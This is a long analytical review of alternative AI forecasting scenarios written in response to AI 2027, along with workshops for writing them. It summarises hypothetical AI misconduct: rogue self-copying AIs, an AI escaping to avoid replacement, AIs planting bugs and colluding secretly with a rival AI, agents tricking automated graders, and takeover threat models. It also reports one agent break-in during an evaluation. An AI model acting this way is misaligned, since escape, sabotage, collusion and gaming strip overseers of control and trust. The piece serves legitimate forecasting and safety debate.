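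The scenario limits AI capabilities on the basis of two separate claims. The first is that the models aren't good enough to automate AI research. The second is that automating it wouldn't matter much, because greater intelligence needs far more computing power for every answer, and no amount of research reduces that need enough. The scenario suggests that human geniuses may be close to the maximum intelligence that a brain-scale system can support.

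To illustrate such a ceiling with invented numbers, suppose a company has enough chips to run a million AI workers of ordinary ability, and a worker with the ability of a genius needs 10,000 times as much computing power. The company can then run 100 geniuses, which is useful but doesn't transform science. If better algorithms cut that requirement a hundredfold, it can run 10,000 geniuses, who can look for further improvements. The crux is whether intelligence far above the human level would still need more computing power than anyone can supply after the algorithms have improved.

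AI 2027's supplement on takeoff speed estimates that human researchers alone would take about 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best AI researchers to one that far surpasses them, and about 95 more years to reach full superintelligence. In its forecast, AI labour compresses that century of work into months. The supplement measures the distance to superintelligence in years of research, which a faster research force can shorten, while Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues measure it in chips, which a faster research force can't make up for.

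One reader praised the scenario for not assuming that large language models can lead to AGI. An author replied that this was a misreading. In the story, systems built on language models do reach AGI, in the sense that they can do anything most people can do on a computer. Their intelligence stops increasing at about the level of a person in the mid-to-high 90s by percentile. Researchers also try designs without language models, but these reach the same limit. The author called the limit "plausible but far from certain".

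A critic in the comments under the post made a good argument against the ceiling, asking how human brains make original discoveries if no affordable machine can. The critic proposed simulated brains with many times more neurons, or ones that stay as adaptable as a child's for much longer. Human geniuses show that matter can be arranged to produce that level of intelligence on about 20 watts. One possible reply is that nobody knows how to copy the arrangement, and that silicon chips may be unable to match a brain's efficiency. But then the ceiling depends on the state of engineering in the 2030s, and there is less reason to expect it to be permanent.

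Other readers objected to the ending. They argued that people in the story's 2035 have money, free time and robotic nannies, so any group that wants children for religious reasons or for status can have as many as it likes. Such a group would grow exponentially even if everyone else stopped having children. An author conceded that the population wouldn't die out, but said that if the rest of the story came true, there was a 70% chance of a crash far worse than the one demographers predict. The author's reason was that AI companions would satisfy many of the impulses that lead people to start families.

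The same objection weakens the scenario's closing argument. The scenario points out that the galaxy has billions of planets that might support life, yet we see no sign of anyone. If civilisations usually built superintelligence, it would have spread across the galaxy and we would have noticed, so perhaps they usually become comfortable and stay at home. This requires nearly every civilisation to pacify nearly all its members, because a small minority with robots and ambition could launch a spacecraft. A simpler explanation is that life rarely gets as far as humanity has. If that is the whole explanation, the silence is almost no evidence about superintelligence. The scenario accepts that it could be, but suggests that the silence is easier to explain if life also rarely goes on from there to the stars.

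None of the comments appears to come from the AI 2027 authors, and they don't seem to have answered this scenario elsewhere.

### How its predictions turned out

"A Medium Scenario" made enough predictions with specific dates to be partly checked. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that are fairly easy for people and used to be very hard for AI. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions from many fields.

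| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model passes 50% on ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think led that month with 45%, and the new Claude model scored about 38%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% in December. |
| An OpenAI model scores 45% on Humanity's Last Exam | Late autumn 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% unaided in November, and about 46% with web search and code. |
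| OpenAI launches a social network of AI-made content | Winter 2025–26 | OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, but announced in March 2026 that it would close it. |
| GPT-6 arrives just under a year after GPT-5 | Summer 2026 | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, almost 13 months after GPT-5. |
| Hiring for new knowledge work falls by over two-thirds | Autumn 2026 | The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that there was no widespread displacement. |

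The authors named the wrong companies for both tests but came within weeks of the right date for the scores, which is impressive for a forecast made in June 2025, when the best AI systems scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2. They were also right that a large AI company would try a social network of this kind, but so far they have been wrong about its appeal. In the story, nearly one teenager in six uses OpenConnection or a copy of it by May 2026. The real OpenAI had given up on Sora two months earlier.

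The labour market has changed in the direction they expected, but by much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the predicted two-thirds cut in all hiring for knowledge work, because a fall in hiring takes time to show up in employment, but a cut that large would have been hard to miss.

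These results provide very little evidence about the ceiling. In the story, AI saturates most of the 2025 tests by the winter of 2026–27, so high scores fit it as well as they fit AI 2027. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 77% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026, but ordinary people can solve that test's puzzles, so it can't distinguish the cleverest person in 25 from a genius. Humanity's Last Exam is harder for people mainly because nobody knows that many subjects, and the AIs in the story have that breadth of knowledge.

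Research mathematics looks like a better test, but the scenario makes an exception for narrow tasks on which a computer can check the answer, where AI is expected to surpass every human. This exception covers the FrontierMath problems, whose hardest tier Epoch AI declared saturated in September 2026 after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Very few people could solve any of the problems in that tier. The exception is reasonable because companies can train a model on such tasks by trial and error, but it also removes much of the evidence that could have refuted the scenario.

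The story's predictions about AI research are the most open to challenge. In spring 2027, its models struggle to contribute anything worth their cost, and by the following winter they automate only a small part of the work. METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that is even roughly right, it contradicts these predictions, but outsiders can't check the estimate. Even if correct, it refutes only the claim that AI can't do the research. Faster research could still run into a limit on how much intelligence a given number of chips can support. The test for such a limit is whether AIs keep getting better at original work while the cost of running them stays about the same.

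### Yitz's timeline: a war over chips

Yitz posted a timeline on 6 April 2025, three days after AI 2027 came out, as a counterexample for readers who thought that story was inevitable. Yitz accepted most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changed the politics, and didn't claim that the timeline was the most likely future. The word "optimistic" in the title is partly a joke, since the timeline includes a depression and a war.

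This scenario diverges from AI 2027 in mid-2025, when a trade war wrecks the finances of AI companies. By early 2026 America has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan late that year, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep it from the invaders. Even the most optimistic plans for replacing it take more than four years. Early in 2027 the Chinese company DeepCent builds a model called A1 that is somewhat better than the company's best human researcher, but DeepCent has no chips left for a larger model. AI progress becomes very slow, and the year ends with some hope of a treaty.

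The AI Futures Project already knew that a war over Taiwan could disrupt AI, and notes that players sometimes invade the island in its tabletop exercises. Yitz's more original idea is about running thousands of copies of one AI researcher. DeepCent expects the equivalent of thousands of new employees, but the copies think too much alike, even when given different roles, so the effect is closer to having ten extremely fast colleagues. If a thousand copies all propose the same ten experiments, the company can run those ten quickly but gets no new ideas from the other 990 copies.

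AI 2027 had also assumed limited gains from extra copies. In March 2027 its leading company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. AI 2027 attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns on coding, rather than to a lack of variety among the copies. The difference matters because more chips would relieve a bottleneck in experiments but wouldn't make the copies more original. A commenter called mishka found Yitz's assumption very questionable and thought it "an important crux". Researchers could test the assumption fairly directly by counting how many distinct and useful ideas a thousand copies produce compared with a few dozen people.

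Kokotajlo replied twice, both times about the ending. He wrote that few people had taken up the offer so far and that this scenario was the frontrunner in overall quality, but that it fell short of the prize because it stopped in 2027. He wanted to know when AGI would arrive after the chip shortage and how that would turn out for humanity.

This was a fair complaint. In the timeline, A1 triples the speed of research, and researchers think they can still make AI about a hundred times more efficient before reaching theoretical limits. With those numbers, AGI might arrive before the new factories open. StanislavKrym argued in *AI 202X* that under Kokotajlo's assumptions, AGI would probably still be less than ten years away even if Taiwan were lost. Yitz doesn't seem to have published a continuation.

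In a separate disagreement in the comments, Vladimir Nesov thought 2027 would depend on whether companies could build agents reliable enough to automate AI research. If they couldn't, each training system would soon cost about $100 billion, investors would go no further, and progress would slow without any war. He didn't think even the leading companies had the evidence to settle this yet. Roman Leventov answered that existing models could already support very reliable agents, and that developers only needed better software around them and more computing power to check their work. Nesov's version is arguably a better rival to AI 2027 than Yitz's, because it doesn't require an invasion and depends on something people could observe within two years.

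The political events in Yitz's story had not happened by autumn 2026. China hadn't invaded Taiwan, and Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, had roughly doubled its quarterly revenue in a year. This counts against the story more than against Yitz's judgement, because Yitz never called the story likely.

### Ånestrand's timeline: AIs on the loose

Alvin Ånestrand, who had commented on drafts of AI 2027, published his timeline on 30 May 2025. It branches off in mid-2026, when a company releases the weights of a capable model, the numbers that anyone needs in order to run it. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out to earn money and copy itself. By November about 100,000 copies are running on rented or stolen computers with nobody in control of them. Ånestrand divides them by aim:

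- 70% try to make money.
- 20% wage cyberwarfare, and most of these began with a government's resources.
- 7% have assorted other goals, such as helping as many people as possible.
- 3% try to do harm.

As in AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. In this scenario, the US and China then let Agent-2 operate on its own in cyberattacks, and some copies rent computing power from commercial providers. Someone at one provider notices, copies the weights and sells access to them. Within a month of Agent-2's deployment, anyone with enough chips can run one of the best AIs in the world. The leading company's advantage shrinks to two months, and the number of rogue AIs reaches about a million by April.

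In *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, which Ånestrand wrote while planning the timeline, Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 after discovering a plan to replace it with a safer system. Constant crises push governments to cooperate, and the world ends up as two balanced halves that share the solar system under a treaty.

The main question is whether AIs that can survive on their own will spread beyond anyone's control before the leading company builds superintelligence. In AI 2027, the safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped. AI 2027 doesn't develop this possibility, and the stolen copy stays under Chinese control. Ånestrand asked what would happen if it didn't, and made separate forecasts of when the spread would start and how many copies there would be.

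Ånestrand may underestimate the consequences of the rogue AIs. In AI 2027, the leading company's net approval rating in April 2027 is -28%. In his scenario it is only slightly lower, at -32%, despite a million rogue AIs at large, widespread hacking and large protests. A reader also thought he had missed how AIs might build up groups of human followers. Ånestrand replied that he had first expected larger effects, but that Agent-2 needs so much computing power that the rogue population couldn't exceed a few million.

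Another reader questioned the beginning, arguing that if OpenBrain already has a stronger model, it could use that model to test the weaker one, show that terrorists could misuse it, and lobby against the release of such weights. OpenBrain might well try, but the timeline requires only one company in one country to go ahead with a release, and Ånestrand lists other ways the spread could start.

No comparable population of self-copying AIs was publicly known by autumn 2026. The nearest event was in July, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The break-in makes it more believable that AIs will act together outside the limits their developers set. It is weaker evidence that they can pay for their own computers and survive for months while governments hunt them, which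 the timeline requires.

The AI 2027 team doesn't appear to have replied to Ånestrand publicly. One LessWrong commenter complained that the team had spent time on much weaker critiques while Ånestrand's "actually worthy" scenario went unnoticed.

### *AI 202X*: AIs with ideals of their own

StanislavKrym disagreed with AI 2027 about what the AIs would want. In *AI 202X*, OpenBrain's systems, called Angels, come to believe that AI should help people without making them useless to one another, so they object to work that replaces humans or leaves them idle. They are neither obedient nor out to destroy humanity. The story resembles the race ending of AI 2027, except that the AIs are partly benevolent and their makers never catch them.

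The Angels pursue this ideal in strange ways. When OpenBrain asks Angel-3 for a smaller version of itself to sell, Angel-3 considers making a mentor that only teaches and points out mistakes, or a saboteur that leaves bugs in its code so that the user has to learn to fix them. Its successor Angel-5 makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI to divide the resources of space. After the Angels rebel, people know that a highly automated economy is possible but don't have the designs for one.

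The stories diverge when the AIs form their values, which StanislavKrym places at "202X or earlier", a date too vague to check. AI 2027 had already raised the question of what those values would be. It says its authors are very uncertain about the goals of early AGIs, and their supplement on the subject covers developers' instructions, reward, ideas picked up from the training data, and even a true morality that the AIs discover.

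StanislavKrym went further, claiming that any system of minds will tend towards one of two attitudes: either it will take over and remove the humans it doesn't need, or it will refuse both to do that and to be exploited. If that is right, an AI that simply does as it is told isn't stable, and the slowdown ending of AI 2027 fails for a reason not given in AI 2027 itself.

The evidence in *AI 202X* is thin, and some of it counts against its argument. StanislavKrym asked the Chinese model DeepSeek to compare two replies to a fentanyl user, one that OpenAI's guidelines recommend and one that they reject for moralising. DeepSeek criticised the moralising reply in English but approved of it in Russian, and attributed the difference to more conservative Russian training data. A model whose moral judgement changes with the language doesn't seem to be converging on a principle. More capable AIs might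 be more consistent, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to settle on either of StanislavKrym's two attitudes.

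## Unpaid replies and commissioned branches

Some of the most detailed alternatives to AI 2027 were written independently of its $2,500 prize. Critics published replies without pay, and a European think tank had started work on its own scenarios before AI 2027 came out. The AI 2027 authors also produced more branches by mentoring other writers and writing a sequel.

### A commentary that became a scenario

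Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through AI 2027 period by period and noted where he disagreed. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* gives his own views, not the institute's. In it, he praises the scenario's authors for inviting alternatives and admits that his notes "somewhat devolve into exploring alternate scenarios".

Harms agrees with AI 2027's conclusion. In the future he finds most likely, people lose control of the Earth to AI, though mostly in 2028 rather than late 2027. He considers the race ending the only realistic one and thinks the slowdown ending would need several miracles.

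He wrote "Full agreement" next to mid-2025 and late 2026, so readers know which parts of the story he accepts. If he had written a separate story, readers would have to guess whether a changed detail was a real disagreement or just a different choice.

His first objection concerns late 2025. AI 2027 follows one leading company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are at least three months behind. Harms thinks the top companies will stay much closer together because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets. He also doubts that one of them would keep a big success to itself for long, since companies need to release their best models to attract staff and investors.

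The key question is whether a company's lead grows faster than its secrets leak. If AI lets the leader do three months' worth of ordinary research every month while its rivals do one and a half, the leader gains nine months' worth of research on them in six months. But if the rivals always learn what the leader knew two months ago, they can never fall more than two months behind, however fast the leader goes.

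This affects whether a company has enough time to slow down for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian news report, describes a show of hands that Kokotajlo held among about 100 people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead. That gives the company about one month for safety, whereas AI 2027's slowdown ending already depends on solving alignment within two or three months.

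Harms also expects China to be stronger. He doubts that it would risk its spies to steal Agent-2 by February 2027, but he thinks it could match or overtake American companies by August, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. He also thinks a blockade of Taiwan is fairly likely by then. He rejects AI 2027's September date for Agent-4 as too early, partly because of the disruption around Taiwan. Here he is working out the consequences of his own changes as well as correcting AI 2027.

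The result is loose as a story. Harms's August entry allows for a blockade, an invasion in October or a nuclear war, and he doesn't choose among them. Kokotajlo marked down contest entries for leaving important questions open, and he might have done the same here. But Harms suggests two obstacles to fast AI research that he says AI 2027 doesn't discuss. One is management, since combining the work of more and more AI workers may take exponentially more computing power. The other is what he calls "cancerous memes", ideas that make AIs rebel and try to persuade other AIs to rebel. Researchers could look for both in large groups of AI agents.

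He also explains why a story with no surprises will usually be too fast. A technical breakthrough might speed AI up by some months, but a war or strict regulation could delay it by years, so surprises slow AI down on average. He puts the median date for loss of control at around 2030 or 2031.

### Harm from AI that isn't clever enough

In "Slopworld 2035", titotal, the physicist who found errors in AI 2027's timelines model, describes a disaster caused by AI that is less capable than people. He wrote it in response to AI takeover stories in general. He says nearly all of them assume that AI first becomes much smarter than the best humans.

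It begins when a corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99% of the architects and offers customers a chatbot to design buildings. The chatbot only fills in a form, which older software uses to assemble a plan from ready-made rooms. When a customer gets frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly take over. One developer ends up with a block of flats that has black mould, no room for a boiler and no wheelchair access. He still makes a larger profit than he would have with real architects, because Vastum is selling at a loss to gain market share. The tenants suffer from the mistakes, but have little choice because of a housing shortage.

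The same thing then happens in medicine, teaching and science. AI companies need to justify enormous investments, so they replace experts with AI that can't do the job and say that anyone who complains is only protecting their salary. Eventually an official who believes the hype connects an AI warning system to America's nuclear weapons. The system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

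"Slopworld" diverges from AI 2027 in the second half of the 2020s, when training on coding and exam questions fails to produce more general ability. Its more original disagreement with AI 2027 is about adoption. In AI 2027, companies and governments hand work to AIs that are better at it. titotal thinks they may hand it over much earlier, if the decision-makers can't tell good work from bad and someone else suffers the consequences. People who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 could still disagree about this.

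The architecture story is believable because everyone in it acts out of ordinary self-interest. The route from there to nuclear war is much less believable. Regulators, courts, newspapers, both American parties and the armed forces all have to keep failing while planes crash and the power goes out. titotal accepts that this is very unlikely but argues that his story still has some advantages over the usual ones. He does avoid having to explain how anybody builds a superintelligence.

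If METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research is right, it is evidence against AI progress stalling as it does in "Slopworld". The story's warning about trusting AI too early could still be right, since people can give even a good system a job it can't do.

### Ten endings for policymakers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether AI-run research makes progress fast or gradual, and by whether one developer dominates or several compete.

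CFG began work on these scenarios in August 2024 and sent a first draft to outside experts that September, about seven months before AI 2027 appeared, so they were not a reply to it. They were not fully independent of it, though, because CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, among other experts, and used AI 2027's estimates of computing power to set an upper limit on its own estimates.

CFG built the scenarios from combinations of possible events. The team listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI and kept nine, including whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether the US, the EU, China and others sign a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 (2⁹) combinations. The team then discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

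Ruling out one combination of two answers removes 128 of the 512 worlds, or a quarter. For example, CFG ruled out an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't treat AI as such a high priority. But governments can race because of a mistaken belief. In "Slopworld", which comes close to this combination, the American government spends billions to beat China to an AGI that nobody can build.

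CFG also left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought cases of misuse were more relevant to policy. It didn't consider the omitted worlds unlikely. CFG gave no probabilities for any scenario, so the collection shows what CFG thinks governments should prepare for rather than what it expects to happen.

The two endings of Plateau share the same history until mid-2027. AI companies have run short of good training data. Their agents train on tasks that software can grade, but they often trick the software instead of mastering the task, and what they learn in one field doesn't carry over to others. Investors lose interest. The leading company, FrontierAI, then bets on a final training run five times larger than any publicly known one.

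In the ending "A bright winter", the training run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but cheap and useful tools keep spreading, and people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run produces reliable agents. A competitor matches them within four months and releases a model that anyone can download, with safeguards meant to stop people retraining it for crime. A research group breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The more successful training run therefore leads to the worse outcome. The two endings share the same story up to the training run, so readers can see exactly where they diverge, which is much harder with two stories by different authors.

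Plateau diverges from AI 2027 during 2026 over whether skills learned on automatically graded tasks carry over to other work. In Plateau, AI companies are short of investment by late 2026, but Nvidia's sales growth contradicts this.

CFG consulted 20 experts on its scenarios. The first version of Arms Race assumed that the contest between the US and China would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible, so CFG added it as a separate ending. For *AI preparedness*, its later report on European policy, CFG chose twenty measures that it judged would work well in all five scenarios.

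### Branches written with the authors' help

The AI 2027 team also trained people to write alternatives. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean offered to mentor fellows at MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. MATS's *AI Futures Project*, which describes their winter 2026 stream, lists several possible kinds of project, including scenarios that branch off from AI 2027 with important variables changed. A fellow could work out in detail how a particular threat might arise, or how people might succeed. The mentors promised weekly meetings and quick answers to questions between meetings.

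*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* came out of this kind of collaboration. AI 2027's race ending has one dominant AI in America and one in China, which leaves room for a story with more competitors. Harms had objected to the same part of AI 2027, denying that one company would pull far ahead.

Unlike a contest entrant, a mentored fellow can ask the authors what they really believe before spending months on a disagreement, and can fix a gap in the story before anyone judges it. The disadvantage is that mentors help choose the project and probably select people who like their method. titotal, who distrusts precise forecasts, would be unlikely to apply.

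### The five plans in *AI 2040*

The *AI 2027* team published its own sequel, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Six people wrote it, led by Larsen. Its branches begin with a decision by the American president in 2029, whereas the two endings of *AI 2027* split over a decision at one company in 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend Plan A, but they say its effects in the story are predictions. Critics can therefore accept that the plan is unlikely and still dispute what would happen if governments tried it.

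*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide by a Japanese business consultant, collects the authors' estimates for each plan. C+ is a variant of Plan C.

| Plan | What the US does | Time from automated coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
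| B | Sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Has the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland made the estimates of time and safety, and says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range of odds across five of the authors. Lifland's table doesn't cover a fifth plan, S, which halts the development of more capable AI for at least a few years.

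The plans differ largely in how they handle inspections. In Plan A, the US and China both pause training and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it public, pauses again in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and moves carefully towards superintelligence in 2040. To discourage cheating, each country builds new data centres where its rival could easily destroy them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia.

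In Plan C, China also asks to check that the US is complying, but the US refuses to admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company pauses briefly, then resumes as its competitors catch up. In Plan B, the US merges its main AI projects under the president and starts sabotaging China's. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AIs and moving closer to war. The main question separating Plan A from these alternatives is therefore whether an American government would ever let foreign inspectors in. The authors evidently doubt it, since they give Plan A at most a 15% chance.

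They also slowed the story down, so that without government action AI would fully automate AI research in 2030 rather than 2027. They wanted to spread their scenarios over the range of dates they considered possible, and when the project began, Larsen gave roughly even odds that full automation would happen by 2030. Kokotajlo already expected events to move somewhat faster. If the team's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, a deal in 2029 would come about two years late.

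The authors also seem less hopeful about AI 2027's slowdown ending. They refer readers of Plan C to that ending for the rest of the story, and call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". They no longer expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down by itself. Harms had made similar points the year before, though there is no evidence that he changed their minds.

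Reed Albergotti, who reviewed Plan A in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, thought it read a little like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and personal interest. Kokotajlo told him that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped others would write a more inspiring plan.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a blog post from the day after publication, asked for exactly such competitors. He wanted both predictions and recommendations, and he suggested several subjects:

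- an indefinite halt to more capable AI
- strict regulation at home first, with an international deal later if necessary
- a treaty limiting how many AI chips each country may own
- a single international project, with all others kept well behind it

This request was more specific than the 2025 call, which had let entrants choose what to disagree with. Larsen asked anyone making a serious attempt to get in touch, and invited readers to apply for jobs on the team.

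He also took up an objection by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Plan A lets countries build huge numbers of chips but restricts their use for AI research. Davidson compared these chips to dry tinder, because if the deal collapsed, companies could suddenly use them all to speed up research. The team estimates that research with a tenth of the computing power would be about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. By the same estimate, a collapse that gave researchers ten times as many chips would make progress about six times faster, just when governments had lost control of it.

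Within a day of Davidson's criticism, Larsen replied that somebody could write a new branch of Plan A that limits the number of chips instead of relying on restrictions on algorithms. He thought this might be easier to enforce.

### A joint statement with the sceptics

The AI Futures Project had its most direct exchange over AI 2027 with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. The AI Futures Project published a rebuttal, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", and later that year a joint statement by the two sides on what they had in common.

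They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds what they called strong AGI, something like the systems later in AI 2027. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Both sides considered alignment unsolved, supported more transparency from AI companies, and wanted governments to watch for a secret attempt to have AI rapidly improve itself.

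The two sides still disagreed mainly about whether strong AGI is likely to arrive soon, a narrower dispute than the two titles suggested. One side described slow adoption and the other sudden takeover, but they were partly writing about different kinds of AI. They found this out without either side writing a new scenario.

### How the outside work compares with the contest

The outside work generally had more time and help. CFG spent eight months on its scenarios, and its experts could change an ending before publication. The AI 2027 team spent most of a year on *AI 2040*. Yitz took at most three days and heard from Kokotajlo only after the story was public.

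"Unpaid" is also slightly misleading for some of this work. CFG's staff wrote scenarios as part of their jobs, and Harms published his reply in a series run by a research institute. Salaried writers are paid for months of work whether or not the result is good, while entrants for the $2,500 prize risked earning nothing. titotal is the clearest case of someone who wrote a full alternative with no prize on offer and no employer paying for it.

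The outside writers also had more contact with the AI 2027 authors. CFG consulted two of them, MATS fellows could meet them every week, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with them. The AI 2027 authors seem not to have replied publicly to "A Medium Scenario" or Ånestrand's timeline.

The best-made alternatives therefore came from outside the contest, but the contest entries came closer in the quality of their ideas. Yitz's point that copies of an AI researcher would think alike is as specific as anything in Harms's reply, and easier to test than most of CFG's assumptions. Ånestrand described what would follow if AIs escaped and supported themselves in much more detail than Harms, who expected some to survive by flattery and begging.

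The comparison also favours the outside work because people remember only the unpaid replies that got noticed. Kokotajlo counted about 15 contest submissions, including the poor ones, but nobody has counted the blog posts and comments that offered a different future and went unread. If 300 people wrote unpaid replies and ten were good, the success rate would be about 3%, compared with nearly 7% for the contest if just one of its 15 entries was good.

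## Timed scenario-writing sessions

A contest entry can take months of solitary work, and the AI 2027 prize drew only about 15 entries, most of them weak. A timed session takes much less effort. The organisers bring a group together and have everyone write at once for a set time. Within a few hours, each writer has readers who can say which parts they don't believe.

### AI Impacts' workshop of June 2021

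AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast AI development, held such a session in 2021. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited anyone interested to an online meeting on 25 and 26 June, from 10am to about 4pm California time. People could come on the Friday if it counted as work for them, on the Saturday if it counted as play, or on both days. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo mistakenly told Sun that the session took place in 2019, though he warned her that his memory was rusty.

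He organised it with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. According to the LessWrong copy of the announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, he was by then working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which supported the event. The organisers had held a trial day some months earlier. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) mentions "two small workshops", probably the trial and the June event, and AI Impacts gave the same count in August 2022.

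In this project, a vignette is a short, plausible future history of AI. Participants wrote one, read each other's, criticised whatever seemed implausible, and revised. The announcement suggested questions readers might ask, such as whether the US government would step in at that point, or how twenty nations had come to agree not to build AI agents. AI Impacts hoped to repeat the cycle until nobody objected to a story's realism.

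One aim was to check whether people could turn abstract views about AI into concrete events. Someone who believes that countries will agree to limit AI, for example, may find they can't write a believable account of the meeting where it happens. AI Impacts wanted to test both proposals for a safe future and predictions of extinction this way.

The organisers didn't require literary talent or even realistic views about the future, and people could come just to criticise. These loose requirements may be why some participants wrote timelines of dated events and others wrote fiction, a split that Kokotajlo described to Sun.

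### What the participants wrote

*The Language of Bird*, which went online within hours of the workshop's end, is a mock transcript of a talk at a programming conference in 2028. Bird is a programming language whose concepts match those in human minds. If a programmer tells a machine to put a strawberry on a plate, the machine will interpret the instruction exactly, but it won't infer the unspoken condition that it mustn't kill anyone in the process. The writer didn't think this future was likely and described it as what might follow if their own research went far better than expected while most other AI research stalled.

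Comparing this story with a forecast would reveal little about what the two writers expect, but the story did start a useful technical discussion. A reader pointed out that an AI could learn the concept "Alice is following human norms" by watching people, but that a safe AI needs the concept "I am following human norms". If people teach it the second concept by labelling its behaviour, it may learn to follow norms only as far as people can tell. The reader had already described this problem elsewhere, so the story did not uncover it.

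Another reader posted a vignette under the LessWrong announcement. In it, AI learns to produce convincing ideologies on demand. People who repeat the party line replace researchers, the quality of computer chips falls, and society loses the technology that made the ideologies. AI progress then stops for many years.

The best-known result is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which Kokotajlo says he wrote for the workshop. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote a history of 2023 on top of it, and so on. He told Sun that the story must have begun as a couple of hours' writing at the workshop. He estimated that it took two months of half-time work, but he posted it on 6 August, six weeks after the event, so either the estimate is a little high or he had started before June.

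His story also has AI-written propaganda spreading during the 2020s, but AI research continues. He and the LessWrong reader therefore both expected AI to become persuasive, but disagreed about whether this would damage the institutions that build AI. This disagreement is more specific than one about speed, but the reader gave no dates, so we can't tell when the two stories diverge.

Writing year by year led Kokotajlo to questions he hadn't considered. Once millions of people were talking to chatbots, some would ask about the chatbots' feelings, and companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He guessed that companies might train them to be dull, and that customers would then demand more personality. In the version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel’s median future)*, he admits that at numerous points the next step seemed implausible, but he couldn't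 think of a better one and had to move on. Readers with better ideas would be most useful at those points.

Kokotajlo's forecast has held up well. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". This is good evidence of Kokotajlo's skill as a forecaster but weak evidence of the workshop's value, because he kept working on the story for weeks afterwards and few of the other participants' stories are well known.

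The story also shows how two people can miss a disagreement about what comes next. It stops at the end of 2026, and Kokotajlo later noticed that it seemed about right to readers who expected AGI to be decades away, although in his own unfinished draft of 2027, AI took over the world.

AI Impacts put some of the project's vignettes in a public collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), alongside films, novels and other writing about the future. Many of the vignettes are drafts that anyone can comment on. Readers can filter the collection by type of scenario, such as a fast takeoff or a government project, and by how strongly AI Impacts recommends each piece.

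### Three hours of writing and a wall

In a later format that Kokotajlo described to Sun, everyone gets three hours to write a scenario and then spends an hour reading what the others wrote. At one session, the organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order, from the fastest AI progress to the slowest. People could walk along the wall and talk to writers whose scenarios differed from their own.

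*[Your name]’s AGI scenario* is a template for this kind of session. Organisers probably used it at The Curve, an AI conference, in late 2024. It includes a question about whether the organisers may print the writer's scenario, which fits Kokotajlo's description of the wall. However, it allows only 75 minutes for writing, with a note recommending more time if possible, so he may have been describing a different session.

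| Part of the scenario | Time | Some of the questions |
|---|---|---|
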